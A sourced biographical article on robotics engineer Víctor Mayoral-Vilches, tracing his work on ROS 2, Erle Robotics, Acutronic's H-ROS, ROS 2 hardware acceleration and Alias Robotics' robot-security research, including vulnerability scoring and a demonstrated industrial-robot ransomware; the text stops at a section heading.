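# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches: from robotics engineering to Alias Robotics

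## Education, ROS 2 and the first two companies

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches is a Spanish robotics engineer and a founder of Alias Robotics, a company in the Basque Country that looks for security flaws in robots. Earlier, he worked on ROS 2, software that many robot makers now build on, and helped found and run two companies that made robot hardware.

ROS (Robot Operating System) is a set of open-source libraries and tools for writing robot software. Despite its name, it is not an operating system and usually runs on top of Linux. ROS programmers split a robot's software into separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages. In a small wheeled robot, one node might read the camera and publish each image on a named channel, called a topic. A second node subscribes to that topic, works out where the path runs, and publishes a steering angle, which a third node turns into commands for the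 motors. The nodes and the messages between them make up the robot's computational graph. Because the steering node depends only on the format of the images, an engineer can fit a different camera, with its own camera node, without changing the steering code.

ROS began as a research tool, and its designers did not guarantee when a message would arrive. Design work on its successor, ROS 2, began around 2014, and the official release followed on 8 December 2017, according to *The MoveIt 2 journey (part 0)*, a forum post from Mayoral-Vilches's second company. ROS 2 is meant for commercial products as well as research. By default, it sends messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an existing standard used in defence, spaceflight and finance. DDS software finds the nodes on a network, connects publishers to subscribers and lets the developer set rules for each topic. For the camera,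 a sensible rule is to keep only the newest image and never resend a lost one, because an old image can cause steering errors.

### Training and the internship

Mayoral-Vilches took two engineering degrees at once. Robohub's profile *Víctor Mayoral Vilches* and his own page on the developer site Launchpad list them as electrical engineering and computer science. The Org's career profile *Víctor Mayoral Vilches* lists Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid from 2007 to 2013, with exchange years at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (2010–11) and Hanyang University in South Korea (2012–13). It calls one of the degrees telecommunications engineering, which is probably the electrical degree under its Spanish name. CompassList's founder profile *Victor Mayoral Vilches* confirms the university for computer science only.

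In 2013 he went to the Center for Micro-BioRobotics of the Italian Institute of Technology and began a doctorate. He did not finish it. He wrote on Launchpad that he had dropped his academic career to concentrate on his first company, Erle Robotics, and Robohub says that he "started" a PhD. Two profiles nonetheless credit him with the degree. CompassList says he holds a doctorate from the Italian institute, while The Org says he obtained one from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in 2015. More than a decade after beginning the first doctorate, he completed one in another subject at Klagenfurt, in Austria.

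Mayoral-Vilches interned in 2014 at the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), the non-profit that then maintained ROS. In LinuxAdictos' *Interview with Victor Mayoral Vilches, co-founder of Erle Robotics*, he said the internship was in Mountain View, California, in the second half of that year. In his Klagenfurt thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), he described himself as part of the group that started ROS 2.

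It is harder to establish how large a part Mayoral-Vilches played in ROS 2. The choice of DDS shaped ROS 2 more than almost any other decision, and the written case for it, *ROS on DDS* (Woodall, 2014), lists Woodall as the only author. The document reported on a prototype in June 2014, which by Mayoral-Vilches's own dating was before his internship.

Mayoral-Vilches's documented early work on ROS 2 was mostly on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that run a single motor or sensor. Standard DDS software was too large for many of them. In *ROS 2.0 Embedded*, notes he posted as vmayoral, he compared two smaller versions, one of 36 kilobytes and one of 600, neither of which was ready to run on a bare ARM chip. Some years later, in *ROS2 on microcontrollers with RIOT*, astralien3000 asked the ROS forum about an old copy of RIOT, an operating system for such chips, in the ROS 2 project's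 own repositories. Mayoral-Vilches answered that RIOT had been a candidate for a microcontroller version of ROS 2, but that the prototype ended up on a rival system, NuttX. He did not say who had written the prototype. The repositories are good evidence that this was project work, though they also suggest that it was a side effort that stalled. When Seth asked about progress in *ROS 2 on embedded platform*, the reply was that nobody at OSRF had had time for it lately. The documents therefore support describing Mayoral-Vilches as an early contributor who spent about half a year on ROS 2, mostly on getting it to run on small hardware. The larger claim, that he was a founding member of the group, is his own. He took a leading role in ROS 2 later, in hardware acceleration.

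### Erle Robotics

The drone work was already under way when he left for California. An autopilot reads a drone's motion sensors and corrects the motors many times a second. The open-source autopilot APM, now ArduPilot, normally ran on a dedicated board under NuttX, and developers who also wanted computer vision or ROS had to add a second computer. The *erle gitbook*, Erle Robotics' handbook, described the problem as how to start programming drones without a budget of $1,000 or more.

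The company's solution was to run everything on one small Linux computer. According to its post on DIY Drones, a hobbyists' site, the work started in late 2013 with BeaglePilot, a project to move APM to Linux on the BeagleBone, a cheap single-board computer. This work led to a product called Erle-Brain. Brown (2014) explained in *Quadcopter drone packs first all-Linux autopilot* that Linux ran the autopilot directly and used the usual autopilot hardware only as an add-on card of sensors. Ordinary Linux does not guarantee a prompt response, which matters in flight, and Mayoral-Vilches told LinuxAdictos that the team modified the core of the system to get that guarantee. Software called mavros linked the autopilot to ROS. He wrote in *Erle Robotics brain and vehicles* (2015) that a program could then control the vehicle by publishing messages to ROS topics.

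The company built a quadcopter, a plane and a wheeled rover around the computer. In June 2015 it released a €399 edition of the quadcopter with Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. Mayoral Vilches (2015), in *Dronecode's member Erle Robotics launch the first drone with apps*, presented it as a drone on which users could install new behaviours through a web browser, much as they would install apps on a phone. The company followed it with a second Erle-Brain and a cheaper board, the PXFmini, that plugged into a Raspberry Pi. ArduPilot's *Erle-Brain Linux Autopilot*, a page in the project's own documentation, gives some outside support to the claim to have been first, listing the first Erle-Brain as the first open-source Linux autopilot to run ArduPilot and ROS natively. Only the company's own statements support the more striking uses. In Open Electronics' *Erle Robotics, the next generation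 of open source robotic brains*, chief executive Carlos Uraga mentioned defibrillator deliveries and volcano monitoring, then added that the main customers were schools and universities.

Sources disagree about when Erle began and who started it, but distinguishing the project from the company resolves most of the disagreement. Víctor and his brother David, who had trained in business, started Proyecto Erle at the end of 2012 and paid for the first prototypes with grants, loans and their salaries. The company, Erle Robotics S.L., dates from 2014. Gutiérrez (2016), in *Swiss company Acutronic Robotics buys Bilbao-based Erle Robotics*, names the two brothers and Uraga as founders and reports starting money of €150,000 from acquaintances and a Basque public venture fund. Six private investors added €200,000 in May 2015, and Gutiérrez reports that the company "made half a million euros" that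 year, presumably in sales. It had 15 staff when Acutronic Robotics bought it.

Acutronic Link Robotics, a new Swiss firm that traded as Acutronic Robotics, bought Erle Robotics in November 2016. Its parent group made motion simulators, machines that tilt and spin equipment to test it. Euskadi Tecnología's *La compañía suiza Acutronic adquiere Erle Robotics* reported that Acutronic bought all of Erle. Tech.eu's *Acutronic acquires Spanish robotics tech startup Erle* reported that the parties did not disclose the terms, and that Mayoral-Vilches and Uraga would manage the new company. Only CompassList gives a price, €4 million, but it cites no source and is one of the two profiles with the wrong doctorate, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

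### Acutronic Robotics and H-ROS

The new company's main asset was an idea that Erle had already begun to develop with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its name was H-ROS, the Hardware Robot Operating System. ROS had made it easy to swap one piece of robot software for another; H-ROS was supposed to do the same for motors, sensors and grippers. Ordinarily an engineer who buys a gripper from one manufacturer and an arm from another has to find or write a driver for each, and often has to join up incompatible cabling and timing systems as well. The plan for avoiding this ran as follows:

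1. The manufacturer of a part, say a gripper, builds a small computer into it, the H-ROS System on Module.
2. That computer runs ROS 2 and translates between the gripper's own electrical signals and ROS 2 messages. The gripper then appears on the robot's network as a node, and the main computer needs no driver for it.
3. The messages follow a shared catalogue, the Hardware Robot Information Model (HRIM), so that two grippers from competing manufacturers take the same commands and report their state in the same form.
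4. An ordinary Ethernet cable links the part to its neighbour, and a timing protocol keeps the clocks of all the parts together.

The third step matters because two parts can both run ROS 2 and still fail to work together if one reports an angle in degrees and the other in radians, or if they use different message types for the same thing. Mayoral-Vilches made this point on a podcast by The Construct, a ROS training company, saying that H-ROS parts "speak the same language (and dialect!)".

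Ball (2018), in *Standardized Software & Hardware Infrastructure Developed for Modular Robotics*, relayed the company's claim at the October 2018 launch that the module would work with any component from any manufacturer. But manufacturers would have to build the module into their products. The most promising sign of adoption had come a year earlier, when RoboticsTomorrow's *Sony backs Acutronic Robotics' hardware robot operating system* (2017) reported that Sony's venture fund had invested in the company and that Sony meant to use H-ROS in its own robotics division. *An information model for modular robots* (2018), the paper that introduced HRIM, ended with a proposal to make the model independent of ROS, which would also have opened it to manufacturers that didn't use ROS.

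Acutronic also built its own robot to demonstrate the system. MARA, the Modular Articulated Robotic Arm, was a collaborative robot, meaning an industrial arm designed to work beside people without a cage. Most modular arms still use a central controller to direct every joint. According to Coward's *New MARA Robot Arm Is Completely Modular*, each MARA module had its own H-ROS computer, so a joint could hold its position without instructions from the rest of the arm and a sensor module could process its readings before passing them on. Customers chose the number of joints and the tool at the end of the arm. The pre-order price was €15,000.

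Acutronic Robotics announced its robot arm on the ROS forum in *MARA, the modular cobot powered by ROS 2.0*. The company planned a first batch of 20 to 50 arms, which was soon thought too few, with delivery by March 2019. MoveIt, the usual ROS program for planning an arm's movements, existed only for ROS 1, so users had to connect it to MARA through a software bridge while Acutronic worked on a ROS 2 version.

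### The 2018 timing tests

Each module in an arm made of separate computers has its own clock, and the clocks run at slightly different rates, a problem that a centrally controlled arm largely avoids. San Vicente Gutiérrez, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on a six-jointed H-ROS arm in *Time Synchronization in modular collaborative robots*. Mayoral-Vilches was the last of the six authors, who still listed Erle Robotics as their affiliation two years after the sale.

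The arm consisted of three motor modules with two joints each. A single chain of Ethernet cable connected these and a distance sensor to a PC, which acted as the controller. Each part published a timestamped message every 100 milliseconds for ten minutes, and the PC recorded when each message arrived. The delay is $L = t_{SUB} - t_{PUB}$, the arrival time minus the publishing time, which is accurate only if the sender's and the PC's clocks agree.

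With ROS 2's standard timers and no clock synchronisation, the messages slipped by almost 100 milliseconds within ten seconds. This happened because the standard timer waited a full 100 milliseconds after each task, so the time each task took added up, at roughly one millisecond per message. The team replaced it with a Linux timer that fires at fixed clock times, and on a real-time version of Linux the message timestamps were then accurate to under 100 microseconds. Arrivals still drifted, this time because the clocks disagreed. The team fixed this with the Precision Time Protocol, a standard in which the network hardware stamps the timing signals. It brought the clocks to within a microsecond of each other, and messages now took one to two milliseconds to arrive. A tool moving at one metre per second travels one or two millimetres in that time.

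Then the team filled the network to 90% of its capacity with unrelated traffic. At first the congestion severely disrupted communication, and the delays almost disappeared only after the team gave the sensor and motor messages priority on the network. With that priority, the experiments support the millisecond delays reported in the paper's abstract. The team timed only the messages from the arm to the controller and assumed that commands in the other direction would behave alike. The results also depend on an accurate timer that the team had added, since ROS 2 did not yet have one.

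A companion study from the same month, *Towards a distributed and real-time framework for robots* (San Vicente Gutiérrez, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2018), tested ROS 2 for missed deadlines. The team sent ROS 2 messages from a PC to a small embedded computer and back, and counted any round trip over 10 milliseconds as a miss. Misses were common when other programs kept the processors busy, and giving the ROS 2 programs real-time priority greatly reduced them. The misses returned when the team added 80 megabits per second of other traffic, because under heavy network load Linux hands incoming data to a low-priority background process, which has to wait when the machine is busy. After the team raised that process's priority, the system missed almost no deadlines in ten minutes.

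Whether "almost none" is good enough depends on the machine. San Vicente Gutiérrez and colleagues classed collaborative arms as "firm" real-time systems, in which a late message is useless but an occasional one does no great harm. Their example of a "hard" system was anti-lock brakes, which cannot tolerate any late messages. The researchers also warned that a ten-minute test is usually too short to reveal the worst case.

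Other researchers have since taken the question much further. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes intensive work on guaranteeing the total delay from sensor to motor, including methods that calculate it without a full prototype. The 2018 papers reported measurements from particular set-ups, which are weaker than guarantees, but they also identified practical causes of delay and ways to remove them.

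### The closure of Acutronic Robotics

Acutronic Robotics closed before H-ROS could become a standard. Robotiq's news round-up *What's New In Robotics?* of 26 July 2019 reported a blog post in which the company announced that it would close on 31 July because of funding difficulties it could not overcome. The Robot Report, a trade publication, added that the company had been unable to agree on either funding or an acquisition. It is unclear from this whether investors doubted the technology, the market or the terms. MARA's promised delivery date had passed four months earlier, and the reports of the closure do not give the number of arms that reached customers. Mayoral-Vilches had already turned to robot security in 2018, while Acutronic was still preparing MARA for sale.

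## Hardware acceleration for ROS 2

From 2021, Mayoral-Vilches worked on making robots' software run faster while continuing his security work at Alias Robotics and a doctorate in robot security that he had begun in 2020. The earlier timing tests at Acutronic had dealt with messages that arrived late. The new work dealt with how long a robot takes to process its data, although the overhead of passing messages also mattered.

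A robot arm that has to stop short of a person's hand must process each camera image in a fraction of a second, and a mobile robot must do so on battery power. Many robots process these images on a general-purpose processor (CPU), which can run any program but is seldom the fastest or most energy-efficient chip for a particular one. Hardware acceleration means moving a computation to a chip better suited to it, such as a graphics chip (GPU), which applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once, or an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture for a particular computation.

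Few roboticists know how to program an FPGA. Roboticists usually write C++ programs and connect them as nodes, while FPGA work involves laying out the paths data takes through a circuit. In *Simplifying hardware acceleration for robots with ROS 2*, Mayoral-Vilches argued that earlier attempts to bring FPGAs to ROS had relied on users having the skills of a hardware engineer.

### Xilinx and the working group

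According to The Org, Mayoral-Vilches worked as a robotics system architect at Xilinx, a maker of FPGAs, in 2021. That spring he posted Xilinx's *Proposal for ROS 2 Hardware Acceleration Working Group (HAWG)* on the ROS forum. The group would first build tools for including accelerated code in ordinary ROS packages, then provide examples, benchmarks and demonstrations on real robots. He also wrote that CPUs generally use ten to a hundred times as much power as specialised circuits, but he gave no measurements, and Xilinx stood to benefit from the comparison.

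He sent out the invitation to the group's first meeting on 8 June 2021. His own account and the official ROS 2 documentation both name him as the group's lead. The documentation lists it among the community groups, which the ROS 2 steering committee encouraged but did not run.

Forum members welcomed the proposal, but several engineers with experience of accelerators had doubts. One, who built high-speed cameras, complained about having to buy ready-made circuit designs that only the vendor could inspect or repair. Another thought robotics teams had too few people and too little money for this kind of work, and recommended concentrating on the slowest operations in perception. The proposal also relied on OpenCL, a programming language meant to work on any maker's chips. Nvidia had not released an OpenCL driver for its popular Jetson boards, so the proposed standard would have excluded them.

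### REP-2008 and the RobotCore architecture

Within months Mayoral-Vilches had largely accepted the point about OpenCL. He began drafting a standard, REP-2008 (a ROS Enhancement Proposal), in August 2021 and asked for comments in Xilinx's *REP-2008 RFC*. There he said that almost nobody wrote accelerated code in OpenCL any more. Programmers used CUDA for Nvidia's chips, HIP for AMD's and a form of C++ for Xilinx's. Chipmakers were also producing their own modified copies of ROS packages, which left the maintainers of the originals with several rival versions to reconcile.

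He chose to standardise the build, the process that turns source code into something a machine can run, without changing the languages. *RobotCore* (Mayoral-Vilches, Neuman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting architecture. For example, an engineer might want to shrink camera images on the KV260, a Xilinx board, using an accelerated function, or kernel, that already exists.

1. The package's build file contains a general instruction that names the kernel and its source file. An extension to ament, the ROS 2 build system, passes the job to the chipmaker's own tools. One such extension handles Xilinx chips and another handles Nvidia's.
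2. The engineer runs colcon, the usual command for building ROS 2 software, and adds an option naming the KV260. A second extension selects the right target and can also emulate the board for an engineer who doesn't have one.
3. A firmware package supplies the low-level files that the board needs. Each chipmaker maintains its own packages, so changing boards means selecting a different one.
4. When the program runs, a Linux tool called LTTng records the time at which the data reaches chosen points in the code. This tracing shows which steps are slow, and it adds less than 5.5 microseconds to a message's journey.

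An engineer who leaves out the option gets the ordinary CPU version, so a single package can serve every user.

The main drawback of the standard's neutrality between chipmakers was that it could not say how to write a kernel. A forum member, LiyouZhou, objected that anyone who wrote a new ROS library would still need separate kernels for Xilinx, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and would rarely have the skill or time to write them. LiyouZhou proposed adopting Halide, a language designed to produce code for many kinds of chip from one source. Mayoral-Vilches replied that the chipmakers' own experts would write most kernels, and that Halide was unlikely to succeed where OpenCL had failed. Anyone who wanted Halide could add it as an extension.

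His reply is convincing for engineers who use existing kernels, since they can switch chips by changing a build option. It is less convincing for those with a new algorithm, who must still do the hardest part of the job separately for each make of chip. The sample build file in Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Hardware Acceleration Architecture and Conventions*, the published text of REP-2008, shows the difference, with a well-tested setting for Xilinx chips and a "best effort" one for all others. The plan also depended on chipmakers being willing to do the work. Mayoral-Vilches hoped that ROS would follow TensorFlow, a machine-learning library so popular that every chipmaker had to support it.

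### The move to Acceleration Robotics

AMD completed its $49 billion purchase of Xilinx in February 2022. Mayoral-Vilches left at about that time to found Acceleration Robotics in Vitoria-Gasteiz, but pages from that summer differ on his employer. The byline of *Simplifying hardware acceleration*, published in July, lists him at AMD. On 24 July, Acceleration Robotics described him in *Towards Robot Accelerators, Democratizing Hardware Acceleration in Robotics* (2022) as a former Xilinx architect who had left to create the company.

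The byline was probably out of date. Acceleration Robotics had already published the article behind the forum post *Hardware accelerated ROS 2 pipelines and towards the Robotic Processing Unit (RPU)* (2022), which appeared before the working group's meeting on 31 March. In the *RobotCore* paper that May, Mayoral-Vilches listed his affiliations as Acceleration Robotics, the University of Klagenfurt and Alias Robotics. The byline still helps establish the earliest date he could have left, because it places him in a division that AMD formed only after it bought Xilinx. He therefore most likely left in February or March 2022. Wessling (2022), in *Acceleration Robotics, AMD partner to design robotic compute architectures with ROS*, dates the company to 2020, but that was before Mayoral-Vilches joined Xilinx. The Org's date of 2022 fits the company's own account better.

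He continued to lead the working group, which now also served his company's business. In June 2022 Acceleration Robotics launched a commercial product called ROBOTCORE, nearly the same name as the open architecture in the paper. The company explained in *The ROS 2 Hardware Acceleration Stack* that it maintained open versions of several parts of the system and sold the complete one, with support and documentation. In September it announced a partnership with AMD, so he was again working with his former employer, this time as a supplier.

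### The perception example

Mayoral-Vilches wrote the *RobotCore* paper with Sabrina Neuman, Brian Plancher and Vijay Janapa Reddi, who were all then at Harvard, with Plancher also at Barnard College. The three had previously worked together on a method for designing accelerators to suit a particular robot's shape. According to the company's July release, Mayoral-Vilches led the research, and Reddi's Harvard laboratory specialised in how circuits, processor design and software affect one another. The paper does not list who did what. Xilinx funded the work, and IROS, a major robotics conference, accepted the paper.

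The team tested the architecture on two nodes from a popular ROS 2 image package. The "rectify" node corrects the distortion in a camera image and sends the result to the "resize" node. The team first ran both nodes on the KV260's CPU, with tracing switched on. Passing messages through the layers of ROS 2 took over 73.3% of the total time, and processing the images took the rest.

These shares limit what a faster chip can do. If the original run takes one unit of time and an accelerator makes the image processing $k$ times faster, the new time is

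$$T = 0.733 + \frac{0.267}{k}$$

Accelerating only the image processing can save at most about 26.7%, because the time never falls below 0.733 however large $k$ becomes. When the team moved the two computations to the FPGA and left the messages unchanged, the gain was 6.22%. By the same formula, that equals making the image processing only about 1.3 times faster, partly because each image now had to go from the CPU's memory to the FPGA and back for each node.

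Letting the accelerated steps pass data directly to each other changes the limit. The rectified image then stays on the FPGA, and the message between the two nodes no longer goes through the CPU. If this removes a fraction $f$ of the message-passing time, the formula becomes

$$T = 0.733(1-f) + \frac{0.267}{k}$$

and the most that acceleration can save rises to $26.7\% + 73.3\% \times f$. Removing a third of the message time, for example, would raise the limit to about 51%.

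Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They first merged both steps into one kernel, which gave a speedup of 26.96% over the CPU but required a new node and a redesigned kernel. They then left the two kernels unchanged and streamed data between them through a queue on the FPGA. This gave a speedup of 24.42%, and engineers can reuse the queue with other nodes after adapting it to their data. Mayoral-Vilches gives both figures in a chapter of his thesis that reuses the paper. The second is more useful for most roboticists, since the aim was to spare them from redesigning hardware.

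The similarity between 26.96% and the old limit of 26.7% is a coincidence. The merged kernel saved time on both processing and communication, but fell well short of what direct passing could in principle achieve. Images still had to enter and leave the FPGA, and when the team examined a run of the merged kernel, communication was again the bottleneck.

The result comes from one short pipeline on one Xilinx board, with each figure averaged over a 60-second run. The architecture was meant to support GPUs too, but the paper left GPU benchmarks to later work. The paper's modest percentages are also useful for judging the advertising of Acceleration Robotics, which launched ROBOTCORE with claims of speedups "surpassing 500x modern processors". A speedup of that size on one function may be real but make the robot only slightly faster if the function takes up a small share of the total time.

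### RobotPerf

The tracing work led to the wider question of which computer a robot builder should buy. Chipmakers choose their own tests, so their figures are hard to compare. *RobotPerf* (Mayoral-Vilches, Jabbour et al., 2023) offered a common set of 19 ROS 2 tasks in perception, localisation, control and manipulation. Its 19 authors again included Neuman, Plancher and Reddi, as well as employees of AMD, Intel and Ford. The benchmark measures latency, throughput and power use, but does not check whether the robot's answers are correct.

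RobotPerf can time a task in two ways. In a black-box test, one added node plays recorded data into the software and another logs when the result comes out. Engineers can do this without changing the software, but the extra nodes add traffic, and the test doesn't show how long each stage took. A grey-box test uses tracing points inside the ROS 2 layers and, where engineers choose to add them, inside the nodes. This takes more effort but shows what happens at each stage, with an average overhead of only 3.3 microseconds.

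In one comparison, the team resized images on an AMD board with and without an accelerator running in its FPGA. The accelerator cut the delay from 173 milliseconds to 15, an 11.5-fold improvement and the largest of the comparison's three perception results. Mayoral-Vilches's company was testing its own product, ROBOTCORE Perception, but the team published the benchmark code and results for others to check. The improvement applies to resizing alone and is little evidence of how a whole robot would perform.

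An Intel laptop processor beat Nvidia's AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots, on four of the five control tasks, but was 6.5 times slower on the fifth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that no single computer suits every job and that builders should test the tasks their robot will perform.

### The standard, the company and the group by 2026

REP-2008 took more than a year to reach a vote. After comments from the steering committee in 2022, Mayoral-Vilches rewrote much of it and removed a scheme for categorizing accelerators, as he reported in *Robotic Processing Unit and ROBOTCORE*. The later text also made the colcon extension optional. The committee then agreed that the proposal could go forward as a draft if the working group approved, and *REP 2008 final review and draft vote* (2022) set the group's vote for 13 December. By July 2026 the full text was on the official REP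 site. Publication does not oblige anyone to follow it, and the text leaves adoption to the chipmakers.

The working group wound down sooner. The Open Robotics forum lists the group's 23rd meeting in July 2023. When a member asked in October 2024 whether the group still existed, the answer in *Hardware Acceleration WG still active?* was that there were no plans to meet and that the work had "pivoted towards more customer deployments and less community building".

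In September 2022, Acceleration Robotics released an open design for a robot computer combining CPUs, a GPU and an FPGA, according to Novobrief's *Vitoria-based Acceleration Robotics open sources the first robotic processing unit* (2022). Two months later, it announced that it was taking over TechnoYantra, a robotics consultancy in India. Mayoral-Vilches's brother David became Acceleration Robotics' chief revenue officer in April 2024, according to The Org's *David Mayoral-Vilches*.

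The latest launch on record came that October, when Acceleration Robotics (2024) announced ROBOTCORE Collaborative, an FPGA system that steers a robot arm away from people. The company promised response times in microseconds, but the same press release reported an average processing time of 37.7 milliseconds. That is thousands of times longer than a few microseconds, though the system was about 29 times faster than the CPU used for comparison. It is unclear how active the company has been since then.

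In 2026, ROS developers were still working on the bottleneck from the perception example. A new group on accelerated memory transport held its first meeting that February. According to *Meeting Summary for Accelerated Transport Working Group 02/11/2026* (2026), the members discussed an Nvidia prototype that would let nodes exchange images and other large messages held in memory outside the CPU.

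## Founding Alias Robotics and finding flaws in robots

In 2018, after about five years of building robots, Mayoral-Vilches began to study how someone might attack them. Robot makers had long worked to prevent accidents but had paid far less attention to deliberate interference. In his thesis, he described safety as protecting the surroundings from the robot, and security as protecting the robot from its surroundings. He traced the industry's safety standards to the aftermath of the first death caused by a robot, in 1979, but found little research on robot security from before 2016.

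A collaborative robot arm relies on limits to its force and movement to avoid hurting the people beside it, but an attacker who reaches the controller may be able to change those limits. In 2017, the American security company IOActive published *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, which described such an attack on arms made by the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots. The attack combined six flaws to alter the safety limits and disable the emergency buttons.

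The thesis credits three other groups that had begun working on the problem around 2016: Lera's in Spain, Dieber's at Joanneum Research in Austria, and one led by White in San Diego and Caiazza in Italy. They mostly built defences for ROS, such as encryption and access control. Mayoral-Vilches chose offensive security, which means attacking a system with permission, or in a laboratory, to find its flaws before others do. He reasoned that a complex robot has so many ways in that a defender has to learn which ones an attacker would use.

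### The company and its first team

Accounts date the founding of Alias Robotics to either 2017 or 2018, and its early papers fit both. The company was working in Vitoria-Gasteiz by June 2018, when *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens et al., 2018) presented a method for testing a robot's security. Eleven of the paper's 13 authors worked at Alias, and the other two at the University of Twente. Five of the eleven, including Mayoral-Vilches, had written a 2017 paper on H-ROS together, so much of the company's first team had already been building modular robots.

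His brother David, a co-founder of Erle Robotics, and Endika Gil-Uriarte were also among the eleven, though the paper does not give David's job. Unai Ayúcar-Carbajo had co-authored work with the company by December 2019. In his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches thanked Endika and Unai for running the company from day to day while he concentrated on research. He was also the lead author of most of the company's early papers, so "founder and lead researcher" describes his role in these years better than any title he took later.

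The early papers name public funders and no private investors. Ekintzaile, a Basque start-up programme, supported the work in 2018. *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) also credits an EU programme called Robot Union, and later papers add Spanish national funding.

### A checklist, a score and a database

There was no standard procedure for testing a robot's security, so the June 2018 paper proposed one. The Robot Security Framework (RSF) is a checklist in four layers: the robot's physical parts, its networks, its firmware (the software built into it) and its applications. Each item explains what to examine, why it matters and how to do it. In the physical layer, for example, an assessor looks for sockets that a passer-by could reach and checks whether the robot requires a newly connected device to identify itself. The assessor also looks for seals or switches that would show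 if someone had opened the casing.

RSF extended a checklist that Shyvakov had published in 2017. Shyvakov reasoned that ordinary users would not normally connect to the internal network that joins a robot's parts, but Mayoral Vilches and colleagues wanted that network to be as secure as the robot's outside connections.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Security teams usually rate its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers the loss of data, control or service but not injury. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for robots, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*. Lucas Apa and César Cerrudo of IOActive were co-authors.

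One of their examples was a flaw in the VGo, a screen on wheels through which a remote user can move around a building and talk to people. An attacker on a neighbouring network could make the robot run commands. CVSS gives the flaw 2.84 points for how easy it is to exploit and 5.87 for its effects. The total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. RVSS keeps these numbers and adds two factors:

$$\text{score} = \min(10,\; 2.84 \times Y + 5.87 + 6.42 \times 1.2 \times H)$$

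Here $Y$ rises with the time since someone first reported the flaw, and $H$ measures physical harm. The VGo flaw was less than a year old, so $Y$ was 1.1 and the score rose to 9.0. Possible harm to the surroundings set $H$ at 0.15, which added 1.16 points and took the score to the maximum of 10. If the flaw could have injured people, $H$ would have been 0.35.

The paper compared the two systems on four flaws:

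| Flaw | CVSS | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Robotis educational robots accept commands without a login | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| An attacker can run commands on the VGo | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| An attacker can take over a Universal Robots controller | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A ROS 2 program fails to shut down | 0 | 5.9 |

Including physical harm makes sense for robots, but the scores need careful interpretation. The authors thought the slow VGo posed little danger and gave it a harm rating only to be cautious. It still scored the same as an industrial arm that can injure someone, because both reached the maximum. The Robotis score fell mainly because an attacker would need to be nearby and have physical access. The paper's text gives a multiplier of 1.2 for a flaw of that age, but its specification gives 1.3, which would make the score 7.9. The ROS 2 score assumes that the bug could let an attacker take control of a robot,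 which the paper did not demonstrate.

The company then started a public list of robot flaws. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) searched for "robot" in the main public catalogue, which gives each vulnerability a CVE number, and found only 43 entries. Many lacked the details an engineer would need to reproduce the problem. RVD was meant to record severity scores and, where possible, supply a ready-made copy of the affected software for testing.

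By December 2019 RVD held 110 vulnerabilities. The manufacturer ABB had 61, and Universal Robots had five. Acutronic Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches had worked until shortly before, also had five. A company that invites scrutiny or publishes its own flaws will collect more entries, so these counts do not rank the companies by security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues discussed this bias and warned that researchers tend to publish only their most serious findings. *Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types* (2020) used the database's descriptions to look for patterns among the flaws.

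### SROS2

Mayoral-Vilches also worked on protecting robots from attack. By his own account, he led the work on the method for using SROS2, a set of security tools for robots that run ROS 2, and contributed to the software over several years. SROS2 follows on from SROS, which White and Caiazza's group had made for the first version of ROS.

In the small wheeled robot described earlier, the steering node needs to receive camera images and publish a steering angle, and nothing else. An engineer can secure it as follows:

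1. The engineer runs the robot while SROS2 records which topics each node uses, and turns the record into a list of permissions.
2. SROS2 creates a digital certificate for the steering node, so that other nodes can check its identity.
3. The permissions allow the node to receive images and send steering angles. They also prevent an unknown program from sending steering angles of its own.
4. SROS2 sets DDS to encrypt the messages, and the engineer installs the files on the robot.
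5. The engineer monitors the network and repeats the process when the robot's software changes.

The recording saves a lot of work, but it captures only what the robot did while it was being recorded. A node that sends a message only in an emergency could therefore lack permission to send it unless the engineer adds that permission by hand. The team applied the method to the navigation and mapping software of a TurtleBot3, a small research robot.

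Mayoral-Vilches believed that robotics teams neglected security partly because the tools were difficult to use. In his 2019 survey of 52 ROS users, 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots. The same share said their organisations were willing to invest, but only 26% had done so. These figures suggest a gap between willingness and investment, but do not show what caused it.

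### The Akerbeltz ransomware

Ransomware locks a computer or encrypts its files until the owner pays. In December 2019, Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues demonstrated a version for a robot arm, the UR3 from Universal Robots, in *Industrial robot ransomware*. They named it Akerbeltz after a black goat in Basque mythology.

The team used known, unpatched flaws to enter the controller, either by physical access or from a neighbouring network. Akerbeltz then locked the operator out, disabled the arm's safety configuration, encrypted the owner's programs and displayed a message on the control screen. The team filmed an attack that used physical access and kept the source code private.

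The team showed that an attacker who could reach a UR3 arm could make it unusable. They tested only one product line and did not establish how many UR3 arms an outsider could reach in practice. They also suggested in the paper that similar malware could make a robot damage itself or hurt someone, but they did not try this.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called Akerbeltz "the first known instance of industrial robot ransomware". It was not the first ransomware for any robot. They acknowledge in the same paper that Cerrudo and Apa had already shown ransomware on Nao, a small humanoid robot made for social use. They also cite 2017 work on ransomware for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. A blog post, *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* (2017), had pointed out that production robots were an obvious target for ransom because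 stopping a production line is expensive. Akerbeltz may well have been the first ransomware demonstrated on an industrial robot, though that rests on the team's own knowledge of earlier work.

### Taking robots apart

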